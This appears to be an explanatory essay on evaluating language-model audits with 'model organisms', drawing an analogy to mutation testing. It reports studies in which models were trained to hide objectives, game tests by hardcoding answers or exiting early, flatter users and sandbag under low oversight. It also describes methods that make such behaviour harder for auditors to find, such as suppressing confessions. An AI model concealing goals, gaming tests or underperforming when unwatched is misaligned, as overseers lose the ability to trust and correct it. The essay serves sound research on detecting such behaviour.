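Searching for the mildest killable setting takes the most training time of any plan in the table. It multiplies the training time for each mutant by six, and it ends at settings where another 20 trainings could easily change whether the mutant counts as killed. Most testers would do better to choose ten plausible mistakes at fixed settings and train each mutant 20 times. With another 20 hours, they could retrain the unmutated program as a control for noise.

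Grouping similar mutants saves little time in this plan. If the test set takes one minute per network, testing all 220 networks takes under four hours, so a 28% reduction saves about one hour out of more than nine days. The same reduction is worthwhile for 200 edited copies of one network, because testing them takes over three hours and training takes only one.

Edited copies of the trained network are enough to judge a test set. The work takes no more than an afternoon, plus the time to calibrate the mutation score.

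In a comparison of repair tools, making the mutants takes little of the computing time. Kim and colleagues ran each tool ten times, and in their main comparison they limited each run of the search methods to 20 times the training time. For a model that trains in one hour, that is up to 200 hours per tool and fault, or up to 6,000 hours for three such tools on ten mutants. Making the mutants takes 220 hours, less than 4% of the total. Using edited networks would save most of those 220 hours, but these tools can't repair them, because they work on faulty training programs and an edited network doesn't have one.

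## Building faulty models to evaluate audits

Like repair tools, audits of language models have too few known faults to be tested on. When misbehaviour arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes. Researchers therefore test audits on model organisms, which are models in which they have planted the misbehaviour.

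### How researchers plant a behaviour

Researchers usually start with a finished chat assistant and fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples about a single behaviour. These can be chat transcripts in which an assistant shows the behaviour, or synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, that describe it. A third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the one that shows the behaviour.

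In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game on a model they had trained to exploit its reward system and conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the hidden objective. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. People can't audit the same model again once they know the answer, but AI agents can, so later studies mostly use agents as auditors.

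One such study, AuditBench, planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat assistant. Each responds as a fictitious model called PRISM-4. The behaviours include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hardcoding the expected answers when a programming problem is impossible.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 chat transcripts that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed when asked directly. Sheshadri and colleagues considered this unrealistic for a model that hides its behaviour competently, so they trained the models again to stop them confessing. The milder version used confessions rewritten to reveal nothing, and the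 stronger version also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

### The same behaviours, easier or harder to find

The auditor in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. It chatted with the target model, usually with one extra tool, and then named ten possible behaviours. The audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of 13 configurations 16 times on every target model.

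Averaged over the configurations, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that learned from transcripts and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

The best tool used a helper model to write varied text openings, which the target then continued outside the chat format. Across all 56 models, it raised the success rate from 35.5% with chat alone to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from the document-trained models, where it reached 86.6% with the milder training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. This makes sense because those models had been trained to continue texts. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

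The training recipe mainly changed how much the extra tools helped, since success with chat alone varied much less. With the milder training against confession, chat alone succeeded in 40.2% of runs on document-trained models and about 34% on transcript-trained ones. Its overall average of 35.5% implies a rate of about 34% on the models with the stronger training.

Some of that difference may come from how Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools. They refined them on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder training against confession, so no tool was adapted to the stronger kind. One of their case studies involves a model that had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation. Chat alone found the behaviour in one of 16 runs. A tool that lists recognisable concepts in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, raised this to eight. That is a real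 improvement, but this model is a poor test of the tool because it was one of the 12 used in development.

### The traces that narrow training leaves

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that an auditor can often tell what a model organism was trained on without triggering the trained behaviour. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). They translated this difference into words, and also added an amplified version of it to the model's activations while the model was writing.

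One of the model organisms acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Even on unrelated text, the resulting difference in its activations decoded to words like "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 organisms. With five prompts to each model, the agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

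Their explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict the documents better if its activations always represent cakes. To test this, they removed the difference from the activations of fine-tuned models. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

This suggests mixing unrelated text into the training data as a remedy. Minder and colleagues added different amounts of ordinary web text to 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding a tenth as much web text weakened the traces a lot, and with equal amounts, the agents' average grade never rose above the grade for recognising the broad subject. However, one of the three models also absorbed the planted false facts less well, so mixing can make a behaviour harder to find partly by weakening it.

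### When the behaviour is equally strong

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated these two effects by training models until they showed the behaviour about equally often. AuditBench did not do this, so some of the differences it found between recipes may reflect the strength of the behaviour.

Researchers planted three harmless quirks in two small open models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The experiment covered seven training methods and 61 models. Within each family of models, nearly all versions showed the quirk at rates within six percentage points of a reference version. Tools that read activations were still much more successful on some versions than on others, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find often differed between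 families.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Only two of the eight comparisons involved synthetic documents, the one kind of training for which Minder and colleagues had tried mixing, so these results don't necessarily contradict theirs. Szablewski and colleagues also later found that the data they had mixed into the other kinds of training contained many duplicates. I would still mix in other data when training on documents, but I wouldn't assume that it makes an organism realistic.

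Their most natural recipe was to repeat one stage of a model's original training with some of the data altered to favour the quirk. This was possible because the developers of OLMo, one of the two small models, had published its training data. With few exceptions, the resulting models were among the two hardest in each family for activation oracles and for steering, which adds activation differences while the model writes.

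A method that needs fewer resources made quirks about as hard to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained a clean model on chats written by an organism based on a different model. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases for models trained this way, compared with 41.1% for the organisms trained directly. This may be because the clean model learns the quirk from fairly ordinary answers, without the odd style of the original training data. But a harmful behaviour is unlikely to arise by accident in quite this way, so the low detection rate doesn't make the method realistic.

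### Damage beyond the planted behaviour

A model organism can show the intended behaviour and still be a poor stand-in for a model that a company would release. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two organisms with false beliefs about cakes. Both show the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but when asked ordinary questions, one answers normally while the other starts repeating itself.

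They also examined 80 published organisms that follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. To test naturalness, they asked a language model to distinguish the organism's reasoning on school maths problems from the original model's. The organisms scored 46.7% of the original's value on this measure, and their general chat quality fell to 85.7%. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the loss.

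Damaged organisms seem to be harder to audit with at least one tool, the logit lens, which translates a model's activations directly into likely next words. Among 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, it revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The sample is small and the models are related, but a failed audit can clearly result from a damaged model.

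Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the weights of the organism with those of the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) · *W*(original) + *q* · *W*(organism)

The planted behaviour has its full strength at *q* = 1 and disappears at *q* = 0. Like the inhibition factor in MuFF, *q* lets researchers look for the mildest change that still has the intended effect. In tests, merging preserved the models' abilities and naturalness better than fine-tuning alone.

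Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Your model organisms might be fried*, found a more direct problem in smaller versions of AuditBench's document-trained models, based on Qwen 3 14B. They collected 18,584 responses without telling the models to play PRISM-4, but 15.2% still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of these responses, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those stated the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. An auditor would therefore find the hidden behaviour stated in about three of every 100 responses.

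One of AuditBench's developers, answering a different criticism of the Qwen models, said that the team had barely used them and that its main results came from the Llama versions. Another reader objected that most of the organisms are still decent assistants whose quirks are merely too conspicuous for testing audits. But conspicuous quirks are a serious fault here, because testing audits is the use at issue.

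Researchers may also be unsure exactly what they have planted. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, asked 20 times to describe itself, took the same position every time, while a version fine-tuned on insecure code gave answers that fell into five incompatible identities. A 30% rate of harmful answers doesn't by itself show whether a model has a stable goal or a mixture of contradictory habits. If it has only contradictory habits, an audit designed to find hidden goals could fail because there is no goal to find.

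### A habit that nobody planned

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models accidentally acquired a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later traced the cause of the habit.

The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then checked the reward used to train this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

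OpenAI had applied that reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions also rose without it. Once training had rewarded the habit in one setting, the habit could spread to others, particularly when model-written answers became training data for later models. OpenAI found many such mentions in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It removed the reward, filtered the data and retired the personality, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

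The setting was very natural, since these were commercial models in normal training. But the habit is a poor substitute for the ones that worry auditors, because it was harmless, the models did nothing to hide it, and anyone could measure it by counting words. It was discovered because users complained that the model was too familiar and a safety researcher had happened to notice mentions of goblins, so the case tells us little about how well a planned audit would have worked.

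Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, can produce a habit that is partly planted and partly accidental. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems after making the tests incorrect. A correct program can't pass such tests, but the model can cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests run. The researchers created the opportunity to cheat, and the model learned to use it by trial and error. That is closer to an accident than training on transcripts of cheating, although few real collections of coding problems would have deliberately incorrect tests.

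### What mutation testing suggests about the design

Ahmed and colleagues found that faults introduced before training resembled real ones more than edits to finished networks did. This doesn't settle how realistic fine-tuning is, because fine-tuning starts from a finished model, as post-training mutation does, but puts the fault in the data and lets training change the weights, as pre-training mutation does. The traces that Minder and colleagues found are a problem specific to narrow training, and neither DeepCrime nor DeepMutation++ has a close equivalent.

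Szablewski and colleagues repeated an original training stage with altered data or rewards, which is the nearest equivalent of pre-training mutation. I think this is the better choice where researchers have the resources, mainly because it resembles the way the goblins arose. However, it repeats only one stage, and they expect that a quirk introduced even earlier would be harder to detect.

Most model organisms have a single planted behaviour, whereas 38% of the real faults in the deep learning benchmarks had several components. Faults in language models may also have several components, since in the goblin case one reward produced a whole family of creatures. Researchers could plant several behaviours that plausibly share a cause and count how many an audit finds. They would also have to decide how to score the original model's oddities. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove these from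 AuditBench, so an auditor could find a genuine problem and still fail because it was not the planted one.

Repeating an audit does not show how much the results would vary if the model were retrained. AuditBench runs the auditor 16 times per configuration, which measures how much its results vary by chance on one particular model, but there is only one trained model for each combination of behaviour and recipe. This matters less for comparisons between recipes, since each average covers 14 models, than for a tool's success on a single behaviour, where a second model trained in the same way might give a different result.

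The evidence on how much retraining matters is encouraging but limited. Szablewski and colleagues trained their cake models with three different orderings of the data and found little variation in almost every case. But the tools generally did badly on the cake quirk, which left little room for variation. *Shallow Beliefs* used four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition, which seems a sensible minimum when the behaviour has to emerge from training.

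Researchers need to measure a model organism's difficulty separately from its realism, as with mutants. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) distinguishes worst-case organisms, which researchers make as difficult as possible, from natural ones, which show how a failure could arise in realistic training. If a worst-case organism is harder than the models that matter, a method that succeeds on it should also succeed on them. A reader objected that this is only a hope, and Ward replied that researchers need good reason to believe it. An organism can also be hard to audit for an irrelevant reason, such as damage that stops the logit lens from working.

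A third category in Ward's scheme is constructed organisms, which researchers use any method that works to give the property they want to study. Ward recommends building them with several independent training methods and trusting the results that all of the methods share. This advice is just as useful for testing auditing tools, because a tool's success has often depended on how the model was trained.

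Every organism should also have a healthy control, trained in the same way but without the bad behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) gives a good example, with five organisms based on Qwen3-8B. One of them abandons long tasks after completing 25% to 60% of the items, but only when its instructions suggest little oversight. Its control was trained on the same user prompts, paired with good answers. A tool that detects the misbehaviour should flag only the organism, while one that only recognises the subject of the training data should also flag the control.

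AuditBench's success rates come only from models with a planted behaviour, so they don't show how often its auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the auditors wrongly flagged all three harmless models in the first phase.

Finally, natural cases need records that let others check them. For deep learning faults, Jahangirova and colleagues required a program, a fix and data that matched the source, as well as realistic data. The equivalent for a language model would be the versions before and after the problem appeared, the responsible data or reward, and a version trained without it. OpenAI published a plausible cause and good figures, but outsiders can't rerun the training. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward, which would be the best test of whether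 it had found the whole cause.

Where there is no such record, researchers can at least base a planted behaviour on a documented problem, as DeepCrime's operators are based on fault reports. Wang and colleagues did this with three biases in medical reasoning, one of which makes a model more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. They used pairs of cases that differ only in the relevant feature, such as the patient's sex. If the bias appears in only one case of a pair, the model has learned the bias rather than a general tendency to give one diagnosis.

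### Where the analogy breaks down

The mutation results come from small classifiers, where a label shows whether each answer is right. An auditor usually has no such labels and often doesn't know which inputs to try. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Killing probabilities measured on ordinary test inputs would be close to zero for such a behaviour, however serious it is.

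Some hidden behaviours depend on whether a model seems to be under observation, and AuditBench's models had extra training against confessing. No mutation operator in the earlier studies imitates this kind of concealment. A digit classifier trained with a bad learning rate, for example, does not hide its fault from tests. Researchers can train a model to conceal something, but they don't know whether a model that learned concealment by accident would hide it in the same way.

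Auditors also adapt. They have to choose what to ask, notice clues and follow them up, whereas a test image has the same effect whoever uses it. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a tool for continuing texts outside the chat format, the agent left it unused in two thirds of the runs. A low success rate may therefore be the auditor's fault, and a better agent could change the ranking of the tools even if the models stayed the same. Developers of auditing tools also learn from the benchmarks they use, so an organism that is difficult this year may be easy next year. Keeping some organisms secret would reduce this problem.

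The greatest difficulty is the lack of natural cases. Ahmed and colleagues had 86 faults to compare with their mutants, and even those were partly artificial. Language models have had only a few well-documented accidents, so nobody can yet make a similar comparison for audits. The lessons about repeated training and healthy controls don't depend on such a comparison, because they concern experimental design. But the ranking of mutation methods does depend on one, and there is little reason to expect it to carry over to audits.

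### A worked example with four audit methods

Researchers can still use coupling strength (CS) and behavioural similarity (IoU) to describe how audits of a planted case differ from audits of a natural one, if they replace test inputs with audit methods. Suppose they have one model with a planted habit and another that developed a similar habit by accident. They audit each model 20 times with each of four methods and record how often the auditor correctly names the habit. All the rates here are invented.

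| Method | Planted | Natural | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with the model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Generated test scenarios | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Continuing texts | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Comparing activations | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

CS is 1.1 / 2.4 = 0.46, and IoU is 1.1 / 2.8 = 0.39. The individual rows are more useful than either score because they show that someone with only the planted model would choose to compare activations, one of the two worst methods on the natural case.

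Suppose the researchers plant the habit again by altering an original training stage, and the four methods find it at rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. CS rises to 1.1 / 1.3, or 0.85, and IoU rises to 1.1 / 1.7, or 0.65. For this habit and these methods, the second planted model is a better substitute for the natural one.

That conclusion depends on the list of methods. If the researchers had tried only the first two, the original planted model would have had a CS of 1.00 and an IoU of 0.64 and looked like a good substitute. Each method can change the result here, whereas no single input matters much in a test set of thousands.

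The low rates should be compared with rates from audits of a healthy model. If auditors who continue texts or compare activations also report the habit in 20% of those audits, there is no evidence that either method detects the natural habit, and 0.4 of the 1.1 in the numerator comes from false alarms. The rates are also imprecise. A rate of 0.2 means four successes in 20 audits, which gives a 90% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.38. More audits would narrow this interval, but they would still be audits of one natural case.

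A different natural case could reverse the ranking. Suppose the accidental habit is as obvious as the goblins, and every method finds it every time. Both planted models then have a CS of 1, because any method that detects them also detects the natural habit. IoU is 2.4 / 4, or 0.60, for the first planted model and 1.3 / 4, or 0.33, for the second, so the narrowly trained model now looks more realistic. To choose between the two recipes, the researchers would need several natural cases that resemble the behaviour they are worried about, including some that are hard to find.
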